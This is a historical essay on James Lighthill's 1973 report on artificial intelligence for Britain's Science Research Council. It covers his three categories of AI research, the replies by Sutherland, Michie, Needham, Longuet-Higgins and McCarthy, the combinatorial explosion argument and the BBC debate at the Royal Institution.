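# The Lighthill Report of 1973 and the British government's retreat from AI funding

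## Why the Science Research Council asked for a review, and how it was done

In September 1971 the chairman of the Science Research Council (SRC), the public body that paid for most British university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for an opinion on artificial intelligence (AI). Lighthill had never worked in the field. He delivered his report in March 1972, and early in 1973 the SRC published a version of it with four replies. He approved of using computers to automate particular tasks and to model the brain, but he judged the work in between a failure. Most AI researchers considered that work the core of their subject, and British support for it then shrank for about a decade.

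### AI and its British funder around 1971

Much AI research at the time concerned search. A programmer described a problem as a set of states, such as the positions in a game of chess, and the moves between them, and the program looked for a path from the starting state to the goal. Because the number of possible paths grows quickly, such programs relied on heuristics, which are rules for guessing which paths are worth exploring. Theorem proving was a stricter form of search, in which the program started from axioms in formal logic and looked for a chain of valid steps to the statement to be proved. Other researchers worked on language. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Terry Winograd had written a program that responded to typed questions and commands about blocks on an imaginary table. Several laboratories were also building hand-eye robots, which joined a camera to a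 mechanical arm so that a computer could locate an object and pick it up.

People disagreed about what united these projects. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, addressed to the American military's research agency, promised practical systems for visually guided manipulation, understanding text and advanced applied mathematics, as part of a general "search for principles of intelligent behavior". Donald Michie, who founded AI research at Edinburgh, described the goal more grandly as a systematic theory of intelligent processes "wherever they may be found". This description comes from *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, an article based on lectures he gave in November 1972.

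That goal was awkward for the SRC because its Engineering Board funded AI as part of computer science, while the Biological Sciences Committee of its Science Board handled psychological research on thinking. The SRC's chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, had a stake in the engineering side. The catalogue of his papers, the Centre for Scientific Archives' *FLOWERS, Brian Hilton*, lists the creation of the Engineering Board among his achievements.

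### Edinburgh before the review

Most of the trouble, and much of the British research, was at Edinburgh. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, traces the work there to a small group that Michie, then Reader in Surgical Science, set up in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square in 1963. Michie had come across computing as a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park and believed that machines could think and learn. In October 1966 the university created a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception around him. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist who had become interested in memory, and the psychologist Richard Gregory joined him from Cambridge, and the three held a large SRC grant. Williams, Galanos and Yang (2024), in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*, list Edinburgh with Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon among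 the few centres in the world then working on AI.

The department's programming language, POP-2, supported much of the later British AI research and teaching. The department's best-known product was a robot called Freddy. The team had to build the vision system and the programming environment as well as the machine. Williams and colleagues date the first version to 1969–1971 and the second, Freddy II, to 1973–1976. Freddy II could assemble toy wooden models from a heap of parts, moving pieces aside when they hid others from the camera.

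The founders did not agree on what the department was for. Michie wanted design principles for intelligent robots. Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted computer models that would explain human thought and perception. There were pettier grievances too. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) mentions competition for access to computers and a dispute over who should take on the routine administration after Gregory left for Bristol in 1970. The university responded by turning the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence under a steering committee and giving each research group departmental status, but the tension remained. The sociologist James Fleck later attributed other departments' resentment to the concentration of talent, the "surfeit of publicity" and the AI groups doing so much research and so little teaching.

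Edinburgh also wanted a PDP-10, a computer made by the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation and used by most AI researchers in the United States. Michie's main argument was that American laboratories were accumulating languages and programs that ran on the PDP-10 but not on any British machine, so a group without a PDP-10 would have to rebuild software that its competitors could just load. Sussex, the other main British centre, was also pressing for American hardware.

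Lighthill said the SRC wanted a review because grant applications were growing in number and variety. Howe, who took over Gregory's group at Edinburgh, attributes the decision to the quarrels, which the SRC had learned about. Bushell points to disappointment with results and worry about the price of American machines. These explanations are broadly compatible. The SRC faced a large bill from a department whose senior members disagreed about the purpose of their work, so it had good reason to look for advice elsewhere.

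### The man Flowers chose

Lighthill was one of the leading specialists in fluid dynamics of his generation. From 1959 he directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's centre for aeronautical research, and by the time of the review he held the Lucasian chair at Cambridge. The historian Jon Agar, who worked through Lighthill's papers, gives the fullest account of the affair. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) argues that Lighthill held throughout his career that the best research is tightly coupled to practical problems. Lighthill applied this principle to his 1952 paper, which founded the study of sound generated by moving air. According to an obituarist, he held the paper back for sixteen months to rewrite it so that aircraft engine designers would understand it. The same obituarist noted with admiration that it cited no earlier work.

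Lighthill had also reviewed a field outside his own before. In 1966 he served on a panel examining Culham Laboratory, where the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority studied fusion power. He and Frank Jones, an electronics executive who had been deputy director at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, wrote a minority report opposing further British work on fusion. Hansard (1967) records that in June 1967 the Minister of Technology, Anthony Wedgwood Benn, told Parliament that the reviewing committee had visited Culham once, with one member absent, and had met about eighteen senior staff. The following month Benn endorsed a cut of about 10 per cent a year for five years, because nuclear fission was advancing fast and fusion could contribute power only much later (Hansard, 1967). The cut was milder than Lighthill and Jones had wanted, but it followed similar reasoning.

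Michie may not have known this history when he made an unlucky comparison to fusion research in his reply to Lighthill. Arguing for the PDP-10, he wrote that AI researchers could not make do with general scientific software, just as plasma physicists short of fusion equipment could not borrow accelerators from particle physicists.

### From the letter to the published volume

Flowers wrote to Lighthill on 20 September 1971. He asked for an appreciation of the subject, "its achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs", as quoted in the catalogue of Lighthill's papers, the Centre for Scientific Archives' *LIGHTHILL, (Michael) James*. Agar concludes from his work in the archive that the SRC gave a preliminary steer to a report that only appeared to be independent. Bushell, who draws on Agar's paper, calls it quite a strong steer about what the report was expected to find.

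It is hard to say how much Flowers's steer mattered. Given the principles Agar attributes to him, Lighthill would have been sceptical of research without a clear application whatever Flowers had written.

Letters then went out to British groups. Agar names thirteen people from a list in Lighthill's papers headed "Investigation of artificial intelligence research", and only four of them were computer scientists. The others worked in psychology, phonetics, communications, biology and related subjects. Lighthill's rough notes of the replies show that he also contacted Christopher Strachey at Oxford and Tom Kilburn at Manchester, both important figures in British computing. He visited Edinburgh. In February 1972 he wrote to Michie and, two days later, to A. H. Cook, an Edinburgh professor. Agar suggests that Cook could have briefed him with particular frankness because he was about to move to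 Cambridge.

Lighthill sent Flowers his report on 23 March 1972. A later estimate of his expenses put the work at thirty-nine whole days at £12.60 a day, or £491.40. This is consistent with his published statement that he had spent two months on the subject, since thirty-nine days is just under eight working weeks, though he spread them over half a year.

Flowers next set up and chaired a small group that included nobody from Edinburgh. Its other members were Lighthill, the psychologists Donald Broadbent and Stuart Sutherland, the computer scientists Roger Needham and R. A. Brooker, and G. S. Brindley of the Institute of Psychiatry in London.

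Michie found out anyway when a correspondent, identified in the archive only as "J", sent him the first thirty-five pages of Flowers's submission to the SRC. J had got them from Freddy Lines, presumably the Alfred Lines who had worked, like Lighthill, at the Royal Aircraft Establishment. By August 1972 Michie had written a detailed rebuttal, "On first looking into Lighthill's 'Artificial Intelligence'", but he did not publish it.

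The SRC discussed the report that September and decided to print it with replies. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which the SRC called a paper symposium, contains Lighthill's text and replies by Sutherland, Needham, Longuet-Higgins and Michie. Lighthill's text is dated July 1972, four months after he first submitted it.

Flowers had asked about practitioners, and Lighthill wrote about them, but the SRC withheld the pages on individuals from publication. Lighthill noted in the printed text that it left out "all specific comments on British research work in the field". This protected the people concerned, but it also meant that a review commissioned to guide British funding was published without an assessment of any British AI project. Nobody at Edinburgh could read or answer the withheld criticisms.

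### Michie's objections to the method

Michie opened his reply with questions about procedure, some of which he was still asking in the 1980s. Lighthill had already given a general answer in the first paragraphs of his report. He had undertaken to describe how AI looks "to a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion, to help other lay people on the council before they turned to the specialist reports. He called the result a highly personal view. This disclaimer answers some of Michie's complaints better than others.

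The most serious complaint concerned the Americans. Lighthill thanked fifty-one people for their published work, letters or conversation, including John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nils Nilsson, Bertram Raphael and J. A. Robinson, all leading figures in the United States. Michie stated that Lighthill had consulted none of these five and had only read their work. Lighthill's wording allows for this, but a council member reading the list would have been unlikely to realise it. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one.

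Lighthill's disclaimer that he was a lay person is not much help here, because he reported researchers' opinions as well as his own impressions. He wrote that most of them confessed to disappointment, and he was categorical about robots that combined hand and eye: "Reports from the world's different centres for this work are all disenchanting." The way to check this was to ask the researchers. Sutherland replied that a visit to the AI laboratory at MIT would soon dispel the impression. Nilsson and ten others from American institutions wrote to Flowers in May 1973, but the report was already in print.

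Michie also asked whether Lighthill had followed the accepted practice of giving sources that others could check. McCarthy likewise wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers. That is a slight overstatement, since Lighthill cited Turing's 1947 article, discussed Winograd's thesis at length, and mentioned a 1966 review of machine translation by the US National Academy of Sciences. But he gave no sources for most of his other judgements, and he quoted startling predictions from letters that "able and respected scientists" had sent him without naming any of the scientists. A personal essay can do without footnotes, as his 1952 paper did, but readers of that paper could check the mathematics on the page, whereas his 1972 argument rested on evidence that only he had seen.

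The last complaint was about the robot Freddy. Michie asked whether the harsh remarks on robots applied to British work and, if so, why Lighthill had not asked to see Freddy while he was in Edinburgh. The published text leaves the first question open. Lighthill did thank Michie, Harry Barrow, Rod Burstall and Robin Popplestone, all members of the Freddy team, so he had at least read or heard from the people who built it. An inspection would have taken only an afternoon, though it might not have changed his mind. The first Freddy's period ended in 1971, and the machine that could sort through a heap of parts and assemble a model came after his visit.

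### The other opinion the SRC had

In 1972 the SRC received other advice on AI besides the unfavourable review by Lighthill, a distinguished outsider. Its Computing Science Committee published a policy review that year, with an appendix by a panel on long-range research. Michie reported with satisfaction that the panel, which consisted of computing professionals, had looked at the machine-oriented side of AI and recommended special encouragement for it. Lighthill named the committee's review among the documents that the council should weigh alongside his own.

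Longuet-Higgins, who knew the field from inside, thought the panel had argued badly for more funding. In his contribution to the volume by Lighthill and colleagues, he complained that the panel had grouped an unlikely assortment of topics, from computational logic to picture processing, and called them machine intelligence merely because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought or perception. He remarked that analytical chemistry would also qualify by that test. The panel had not explained what made machine intelligence a single field, and Lighthill had built his report on that question.

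## Lighthill's three categories and the dispute over basic AI research

Lighthill tried to settle whether AI was a single field by sorting its research according to the "long-term motivations" behind it. In his part of the volume he and his colleagues wrote, he began with two kinds of work, A and C, whose purposes he considered clear. He then turned to B, the work between them, which he defined largely by what it could do for the other two.

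### The categories

Lighthill's category A, Advanced Automation, covered programs intended to replace people at specific tasks. His examples include reading handwriting, recognising speech, translating languages, assembling products, packing parcels into containers, proving theorems and inferring chemical structures from laboratory data. He wanted to judge this work like any other automation, by whether it beat conventional engineering. One of his benchmarks was an automatic landing system for large aircraft that used classical control methods and whose failure rate the Air Registration Board had accepted as below one in ten million. McCarthy replied that nobody would use AI for that job, since the system had radio signals to guide it and a runway guaranteed to be clear. The case would be different, he argued, for landing on a dirt strip with no radio aids and possibly some cows on it.

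C stands for Computer-based CNS (central nervous system) research. Researchers build computer models of the nervous system or of mental processes and compare them with experimental data. Their subjects range from the circuits of the cerebellar cortex to visual memory, language and the order in which children acquire abstract concepts. Lighthill avoided the word "brain" because he thought it might make lay readers think of conscious thought and forget emotion, perception and movement. He regarded C as basic science, worth pursuing for its own sake.

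B stands for both Bridge and Building Robots. Lighthill used "robot" to mean any automatic device, with or without a body, that imitates human abilities but is not meant to take over useful work from people. The functions he had in mind were coordinating hand and eye, analysing visual scenes, using ordinary language and solving common-sense problems. These programs worked within a small universe of discourse, the limited set of things they could deal with, such as a chessboard or coloured blocks on a table.

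Lighthill's scheme probably owed something to Michie, whose 1964 report for the SRC on British computing science included a diagram shaped like a dumbbell. One bell was advanced computer science and automation, the other was "Computer-based CNS Research", and the bridge between them was labelled with a question mark. Agar concludes in *What is science for?* that Lighthill must have taken his map from Michie's, directly or indirectly. The name of Lighthill's category C, which is identical to that of Michie's second bell, supports this conclusion. But Michie's bridge was only a channel of communication, and he placed machine intelligence inside the automation bell. Lighthill made the bridge a category of research, which then needed a justification.

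### The argument against a single field

Lighthill reasoned that A and C had clear but different aims, so only B could unite them. He thought B was worth doing mainly for what it contributed to A and C, and that it had contributed little. He concluded that AI was not a coherent field and would eventually split.

Lighthill's critics mostly accepted that automating a task and explaining the nervous system are different enterprises. Lighthill admitted some overlap, since both involve pattern recognition, language and learning. But he thought the shared vocabulary made the overlap seem larger than it was, because making a machine perform a function may be nothing like finding out how an animal performs it. He considered category A closer to control engineering and computer science than to category C, which had more in common with psychology and neurobiology. If A and C had been the only categories,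 he would have given them separate funding and departments.

In 1973 Michie was close to this position on funding. He proposed that the SRC's Engineering Board should pay for the A side of AI and its Science Board for the C side, because computer scientists who knew no psychology were making important contributions, as were psychologists who knew no computing. He later put much more weight on cooperation. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) calls the effect of the report a "shotgun divorce" and defines AI as the area where the studies of computation and cognition intersect. On this account, A, B and C are useful labels, but AI is B, with some of it leaning towards A and some towards C.

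Michie's 1973 reply also challenged the idea that robots were the bridge. He compared them to wind tunnels, which are equipment for testing aerodynamics, the science that links aircraft engineering to the study of bird flight. Robots, he argued, were likewise equipment for testing what he called Intelligence Theory, the design principles that intelligent systems share whether they belong to A or to C. The comparison was well chosen for Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics. But it was risky, because aerodynamics was a mature science that engineers relied on, whereas Michie had to admit that its equivalent in AI was "at a primitive stage".

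### Whether B had aims of its own

The argument depends most heavily on Lighthill's claim that the main justification for B was its contribution to A and C. If B has a worthwhile aim of its own, its failure to help the other two is disappointing but does not remove its justification. Sutherland therefore had B stand for Basic research instead. He wrote that its aim was to investigate the possible mechanisms of intelligent behaviour, describe them formally and find general principles behind them. A researcher with this aim need not care whether a mechanism is the cheapest way to do a job or whether any animal uses it. Sutherland pointed out that Lighthill had given no reason why this was not a useful scientific enterprise.

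McCarthy made the same objection more bluntly. He wrote that most AI researchers would immediately lose intellectual contact with Lighthill, because the three categories left out what was or should be their main activity, the study of information and problem solving independently of both applications and living things. He argued that there might be such a subject because the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors", and any solver, human or machine, has to pick out what is relevant from everything it has encountered.

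Basic AI research is a possible subject, but that does not show it was a productive one. Needham, the Cambridge computer scientist, saw that this depended on whether there were general principles to find, and he read Lighthill as suspecting that there were not. Lighthill's evidence was that programs worked only when programmers supplied detailed knowledge of a particular subject. Sutherland replied that individual heuristics might be narrow while the methods for combining them were general. Needham mentioned one general result, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael. It guarantees that a search guided by estimates of the remaining distance to the goal will find the shortest path if the estimates are never too high. The theorem applies to both delivery routes and sliding puzzles. Needham nonetheless doubted that there was "much to dig for here". Sutherland and McCarthy were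 right that Lighthill had skipped the question of whether basic research was productive, but in 1973 nobody could show that it would be.

Sutherland defended robots with cameras and arms on separate grounds. He argued that when people prepare the input to a program, they do much of the interpretation themselves without noticing. A machine that takes its input directly from the world reveals what the program left out. His example was "dirty pictures". Researchers had not realised how messy most visual images were until they tried to make machines process them.

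Lighthill offered a less flattering explanation of why people built robots. He mentioned a theory that men do creative work, including pure science, to compensate for being unable to give birth, and said that building robots would be the ideal compensation. As evidence, he noted that robots operated in something like a child's world, where they played games, did puzzles, stacked bricks and recognised pictures in drawing books. He tentatively concluded that the relationship between robot and builder was "pseudo-maternal rather than Pygmalion-like", though he called the hypothesis highly uncertain.

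Sutherland answered that a scientist's unconscious motives have nothing to do with the scientific value of the work. The evidence for such motives was also poor, and Lighthill himself had given a more ordinary explanation for it. Computers were too weak to handle a larger world, and games let researchers study problem solving without wasting programming effort on inessentials.

### Three hard cases

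Sorting research by its motivation is difficult when the same program can serve several purposes. Michie complained that Lighthill had put computer chess in B and robot parcel-packing in A. Chess fell under B because Lighthill's definition of a robot covered programs that did nothing useful. McCarthy, summarising the scheme a year later, mistakenly listed chess under A. The mistake is understandable, since chess programs also had a commercial purpose. Lighthill himself observed that computer manufacturers supported them because a spectacular win would help to sell their machines. If a psychologist used a chess program as a model of human players, it would presumably move to C.

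Lighthill listed scene analysis, in which a program interprets an image as an arrangement of objects, under both B and C. The same program for finding the edges of blocks could serve a factory, a theory of vision or neither. Sutherland proposed a stricter test for C, that a model of human thought should reproduce human errors and limitations, such as our inability to hold more than about seven items in short-term memory. He said that all the Edinburgh work fell under A or B by this test, although he understood Lighthill to have placed one Edinburgh group in C. The printed report contains no such statement, so Sutherland was probably responding to one of the passages that the SRC withheld.

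List-processing languages are even harder to categorize. They let a program store information in chains that grow as it runs, so the programmer does not have to plan the storage in advance. Lighthill praised them warmly in his discussion of category A, as a by-product of that work and of "associated work in category B". Sutherland maintained that researchers in category B had done almost all the work of developing them.

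The classification therefore tended to move successes out of B. Lighthill predicted that robots that proved to be good models of human performance would join C, and that robots aimed at practical tasks such as assembly would join A. He similarly treated Winograd's language program as mainly a contribution to the psychology of language. The work left in B was, more or less by definition, work that had not yet proved useful to anyone else. His comparison between the categories was thus not a fair test of basic research, although this does not make his disappointment with hand-eye robots mistaken.

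### What B had given to A and C

Lighthill's critics also said that he had underestimated B even by his own standards. Sutherland credited B with nearly all the new concepts in AI, including list processing and backtracking, in which a program that reaches a dead end returns to an earlier choice and tries another. He argued that researchers in A were under too much pressure to produce results to be able to develop general tools. Michie added that McCarthy had taken conditional expressions from his AI work and brought them into ALGOL 60, a widely used programming language. Michie also claimed that some programmers used search techniques without knowing that they came from AI.

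Needham wrote that AI researchers had done excellent work in packaging techniques attractively, but that many of the ideas were older or came from elsewhere. He called backtracking "a programming technique of much antiquity". Sutherland had presented as recent the insight that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before it considers the meaning. Needham had met that idea sixteen years earlier, and it was not new then. He thought Sutherland and Lighthill both gave too little credit to machine translation, which had failed as a technology but produced useful ideas about language.

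Although McCarthy had invented the list-processing language LISP, he claimed less for AI's by-products than Sutherland did. He said that AI's practical contributions were significant but "mostly peripheral" to its central problems, and that people could have developed many of them without AI in mind. He made an exception for DENDRAL, the chemical-structure program that Lighthill had also praised. This agreement between a leading AI researcher and one of Lighthill's supporters suggests that by-products were a weak defence of B, at least on the engineering side.

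The case was better in psychology. Sutherland reported that experimental psychologists had taken up ideas from B about how people represent shapes and the relations between concepts. McCarthy added that AI had helped psychologists move beyond behaviourism, which allowed theories to relate only observable things, towards models with hidden internal structures. He thought AI's contribution to the physiology of the nervous system had been small and mostly negative. Lighthill himself gave few examples of achievement in C. Sutherland objected that one of them, the visual buffer store (a brief memory for what the eye has just seen), was a concept that psychologists had borrowed from computer science and confirmed by experiments that involved no programming.

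Sutherland also argued that B was needed for training. He thought practical projects required too much specialist knowledge to be good teaching material, and that few young researchers could master both AI and neurobiology. If the SRC supported only A and C, he did not see where people who knew the techniques would come from.

### Fission and cognitive science

Lighthill expected AI research to undergo "fission" over the following twenty-five years. Successful projects in A and C would form stronger ties with their fields of application, while B would lose prestige and then money. He noted that computer-aided design had similarly begun as general research and then split into systems for particular industries.

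Even if Lighthill was right about this, it did not follow that the SRC should stop funding B, since a collection of unrelated projects can include good ones. Needham agreed with Lighthill's general conclusions, but he called artificial intelligence "a rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities. He thought AI was too indefinite for a funder to have a coherent policy about it, and that it would be disastrous either to refuse support to everything that carried the label or to give it privileged access to money.

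In a 1986 interview that Michie quotes, Lighthill went beyond the claim that the bridge was weak. He said he had aimed at "damping down the enthusiasm" for progress through cooperation between biologists and computer scientists, so that each field could develop as it needed to. Michie thought this was nonsense because each field needed the other's knowledge.

Longuet-Higgins agreed with Lighthill that the main scientific justification for AI was that it could help explain human thought, but he objected that Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware. He argued that nobody could understand a computer without studying its programs and the languages people use to write them, as well as its circuits. The corresponding questions about human beings, he said, belonged to psychology, and a computer program was the only medium in which anyone could yet state a sufficiently sophisticated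 theory of cognition. He added that running the program would immediately reveal the theory's defects.

The sciences that AI might enrich were therefore mathematics, linguistics, psychology and physiology, insofar as they dealt with thought and perception. Longuet-Higgins called them the cognitive sciences, then suggested that the singular "cognitive science" might be better because nobody could ultimately study them in isolation. He also sympathised with Sutherland's redefinition of B, because he saw a place for research on problems that recur across the cognitive sciences, such as how people instantly draw on a wide range of knowledge. Bushell therefore oversimplifies a little in placing him firmly on Lighthill's side.

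Bushell and the University of Edinburgh's *Hugh Christopher Longuet-Higgins* both credit Longuet-Higgins with coining "cognitive science" in this reply. Shapiro (2022), in *Antedating of "Cognitive Science"*, pointed out that the passage predated the Oxford English Dictionary's first example, from 1975. The reply is therefore an early printed use of the term, but not necessarily the first, and it is safer to conclude that Longuet-Higgins proposed it as a name for the work he wanted to protect from the dispute over AI.

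### Why Lighthill drew the lines where he did

Agar argues in *What is science for?* that Lighthill judged AI by his long-standing preference for research tied to practical problems. Lighthill had told applied mathematicians that they must span rigorous reasoning, numerical computation, physical argument and application to a practical problem. The fusion minority report and a November 1982 letter are consistent with this preference. In the letter, he complained of people who wanted AI to "dabble in the neurosciences" at the expense of British industry.

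This principle explains Lighthill's approval of A and his impatience with B. It explains C less well, because he himself described C as basic research, so the principle has to be somewhat broader. He seems to have wanted research to be judged against something outside the program, whether a factory's requirements or a psychologist's data. He warned modellers in C against "the besetting applied-mathematics sin" of not troubling to master the experimental facts. In B he saw researchers who chose the problem, built a toy world around it and then judged the result themselves.

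Fleck, the sociologist of AI, instead interpreted the report as a defence of established disciplines against a new one. Lighthill's recommendations are consistent with this, since he wanted AI researchers to attach themselves to control engineering, psychology or neurobiology. But he had preferred applied work since long before he took an interest in AI, so Agar's account better explains his own reasoning. Fleck's may help explain why the conclusion appealed to other scientists.

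Neither reading quite fits Edinburgh, where the research was closer to practice than category B implied. Michie liked projects with possible industrial applications and had helped to launch a company to sell software for POP-2. Agar asks whether Lighthill knew about this and set it aside. However, in December 1982 Michie admitted privately to the AI researcher Yorick Wilks that the team had built the robot Freddy for basic experiments and presented it as manufacturing technology. Michie had already described both purposes in his 1973 reply, listing automatic assembly among AI's useful applications and defending robots as equipment for testing theories.

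## The combinatorial explosion, the televised debate and how the predictions fared

Lighthill's categories could show at most that AI was not a single subject. To argue that its main ambition was out of reach, he had to explain why programs that coped with small problems would fail on large ones. He singled out, "as a mathematician", the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must consider grows much faster than the problem itself.

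### How the possibilities multiply

A program with n choices at each of r steps has nʳ possible paths to search. Ten choices at each of ten steps make 10¹⁰ paths, or ten billion, and a computer that checks a million a second needs a little under three hours to check them all. Two more steps multiply the work by a hundred, so the same computer needs over eleven days. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time, because 1,000 is 10³.

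Sutherland used this version when he restated the argument. In the volume by Lighthill and colleagues, Lighthill described something slightly different, the number of ways to group the items in a program's store of knowledge. A program with 1,000 facts has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three to consider. With 10,000 facts, it has roughly a thousand times as many groups of three. If the program does not know how many facts a solution needs, each new fact doubles the number of possible groups. Lighthill's version is more relevant to his conclusion because it suggests that a program would get slower as it learned more about the world.

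Alpha-beta pruning, which Michie listed among the field's achievements, can greatly reduce the number of positions a program examines in two-player games such as chess. Suppose the program has found a move that secures at least a draw. It then considers a different move and finds a reply that wins for the opponent. It can drop that move without examining the opponent's other replies, and its final choice will be as good as if it had examined everything. With ten choices at each of ten turns, the program at best examines about 2 × 10⁵ of the 10¹⁰ end positions. At a million positions a second, that takes a fifth of a second instead of nearly three hours.

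The program saves this much only if it happens to examine the best moves first, and it saves nothing if it examines moves in the worst order. Even in the best case, the growth is exponential, and the program can look only about twice as far ahead as before.

### Why Lighthill thought general-purpose programs were remote

Lighthill thought that researchers could respond to the combinatorial explosion in two ways, neither of which led to a general-purpose program. They could use general methods such as formal logic, which broke down on problems of realistic size. Or they could use heuristics, by which he meant stored human experience of solving a particular type of problem, but then the program worked only on that type of problem. He therefore called the widespread view that only heuristic methods worked "a serious setback to more extreme versions of the AI philosophy".

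Lighthill's main evidence against general methods came from theorem proving. Logicians had shown that every valid statement in first-order logic, a standard language for writing axioms, has a proof, so a program that generates proofs systematically will eventually find it. This result caused much optimism in the 1950s and early 1960s, but it puts no useful limit on how long the search may take. Lighthill reported that the researchers most involved blamed the combinatorial explosion for "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

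Lighthill found similar disappointments in more practical work. Speech recognition succeeded only with very limited vocabularies, and programs that learned from hearing more speakers seemed feasible only for something like the ten digits. He considered the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted" and handwriting recognition "completely out of reach". Translation programs based on grammar had failed, and a versatile commercial translator seemed unlikely if a program needed detailed knowledge of each text's subject.

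Lighthill recommended chess as a test for readers undecided between his view and the more exciting predictions. After twenty-five years of work, the best programs played at the level of English county club players, and masters beat them easily. The programs looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a formula that weighed many features of the board. People had devised the formula, so Lighthill credited them with the intelligence and the computer with speed and reliability.

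Lighthill used DENDRAL as his example of what detailed knowledge could achieve. The program took a chemical compound's formula and its mass spectrum, which records the fragments its molecules break into, and listed possible structures in order of plausibility. Lighthill attributed its success to an extremely careful study of how structures affect spectra. That study would be of little use in writing a program for a different subject.

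Winograd's language program was a harder case for Lighthill, because some researchers who had shared his pessimism became optimistic again when they read about it. The program queried impossible or ambiguous commands about its blocks and could answer questions about where the blocks had been earlier. Lighthill praised Winograd's thesis at length, including its prose, but thought it supported his own argument. The program relied on knowledge of the blocks to interpret sentences. It could resolve ambiguities by theorem proving because its world contained so little, and even then a large computer was barely sufficient for a slow conversation. Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to "violently" oppose any extension to a much wider world.

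Sutherland objected to Lighthill's remark that one swallow does not make a summer. He pointed out that Winograd had drawn on ten years of basic research, including the programming languages LISP and PLANNER and a style of grammar similar to one William Woods had developed. This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that Winograd's program was a fluke, but it does not show whether the method would scale.

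Not all of Lighthill's evidence concerned the combinatorial explosion. He blamed the poor results of hand-eye robots partly on engineering complications, and he did not show that programs for reading handwriting failed because the possibilities multiplied. His evidence showed that the general methods people had tried by 1972 did not work well. His conclusion that general-purpose programs would remain remote also depended on the assumption that people would have to keep supplying the knowledge for each subject.

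### Replies about search and heuristics

In his review, McCarthy complained that Lighthill discussed the explosion as though researchers had only recently discovered it. They had known about it from the beginning, and "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general heuristics for theorem proving. Sutherland thought that AI would be "a dull subject indeed" if computers could achieve intelligent behaviour just by running huge searches.

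Both men regarded finding ways to cut down search as the research itself. Sutherland argued that learning how to express and combine heuristics was scientifically valuable even if people supplied the heuristics. He gave the example of the programming language MICROPLANNER, in which a program could backtrack when a procedure failed but could not easily take account of the reason. The newer language CONNIVER let a program use that reason to decide what to try next, which avoided some pointless search whatever the subject. McCarthy added that researchers had to work out how to represent knowledge in a program before they could make much progress on programs that acquired it themselves.

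Sutherland conceded that nobody could yet see how to make a program create its own heuristics. But he called Lighthill's doubts about large knowledge bases "almost an act of faith", since it was too early to know how far heuristics would go. That was fair, but the same uncertainty was a reason for caution about Sutherland's own optimism.

Needham gave an everyday example of a heuristic, the sensible but sometimes wrong advice to go first to London when travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh.

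The shortest-path theorem that Needham conceded to AI requires only that a program never overestimates the distance to the goal. This is a problem for Lighthill's definition, because he wrote that a program searching a network needs stored human estimates of how close each point is to the goal. A route-finding program can calculate the straight-line distance to its destination, which is never longer than the road, so nobody has to estimate the distance from each town. Other problems may have no such estimate, and with a poor one the program may still have to examine an enormous number of paths.

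McCarthy thought Lighthill had made the same mistake as the first chess programmers, who assumed that the scoring formula mattered most. Experiments then showed that programs usually went wrong because they had not examined an important line of play, so programmers concentrated on choosing which lines to examine and often simplified the formula. McCarthy expected master-level play to require programs that could recognise patterns on the board. He would not set a date for this, although he stood to lose a £250 bet if programs had not improved on amateur play by 1978.

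McCarthy considered driving a car in an uncontrolled environment even harder than landing an aircraft on a dirt strip. It would "definitely require AI techniques", he wrote, but the techniques were not nearly ready.

McCarthy also criticized his own field. Much of it, he wrote, suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and publishes a paper saying so, often without a coherent account of how it was done. He complained that a newsletter printed the scores of computer chess games as if the players were human, when researchers needed to know why a program had missed the right move. This fault made it harder to answer Lighthill, because researchers who could not explain why a program worked on a small problem could not predict whether it would work on a large one.

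### The debate at the Royal Institution

In 1973 the BBC staged a debate on the subject at the Royal Institution in London for its series *Controversy*. Rupert Cole, a curator at the Science Museum, describes the format as one speaker presenting a controversial thesis to a panel of opponents and an audience. The programme took its title, *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, from Lighthill's thesis, and its description lists Gregory, McCarthy and Michie as the other speakers. The chemist George Porter chaired the debate.

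This thesis was narrower than the report. A person could agree that robots with anything like human intelligence were far off and still think that basic AI research deserved support. McCarthy planned to argue roughly this, according to his notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (McCarthy, 1973). He wrote that it should be enough to show that there were real questions about intellectual mechanisms and that experiments could help to answer them. Making machines as intelligent as humans might take a long time, and he asked why anyone should say that the field had failed after twenty-five years.

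Another of McCarthy's notes can be read as an answer to Lighthill's argument that problem solving is no good without emotions and relationships, because there is no way to see which problems are the right ones. McCarthy suggested that humans should perhaps keep making that decision themselves for now. He also meant to ask whether Lighthill would advocate doing genetics on elephants. Geneticists prefer fruit flies, and McCarthy liked a Soviet colleague's description of chess as the fruit fly of AI.

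These were plans, and he may not have used all of them. In a letter to Dominic Flessati of the BBC, McCarthy (1974) described one exchange that did take place. Lighthill had said that hydrodynamics, his own speciality, was also to some extent played out. McCarthy responded that he did not identify the field of AI with his own career. The BBC kept this dig but cut the statement that provoked it. McCarthy regretted the cut because scientists who knew more about physics than about AI could have used the statement to calibrate Lighthill's pessimism. Otherwise he thought the editing was fair and the condensed version was on the whole an improvement.

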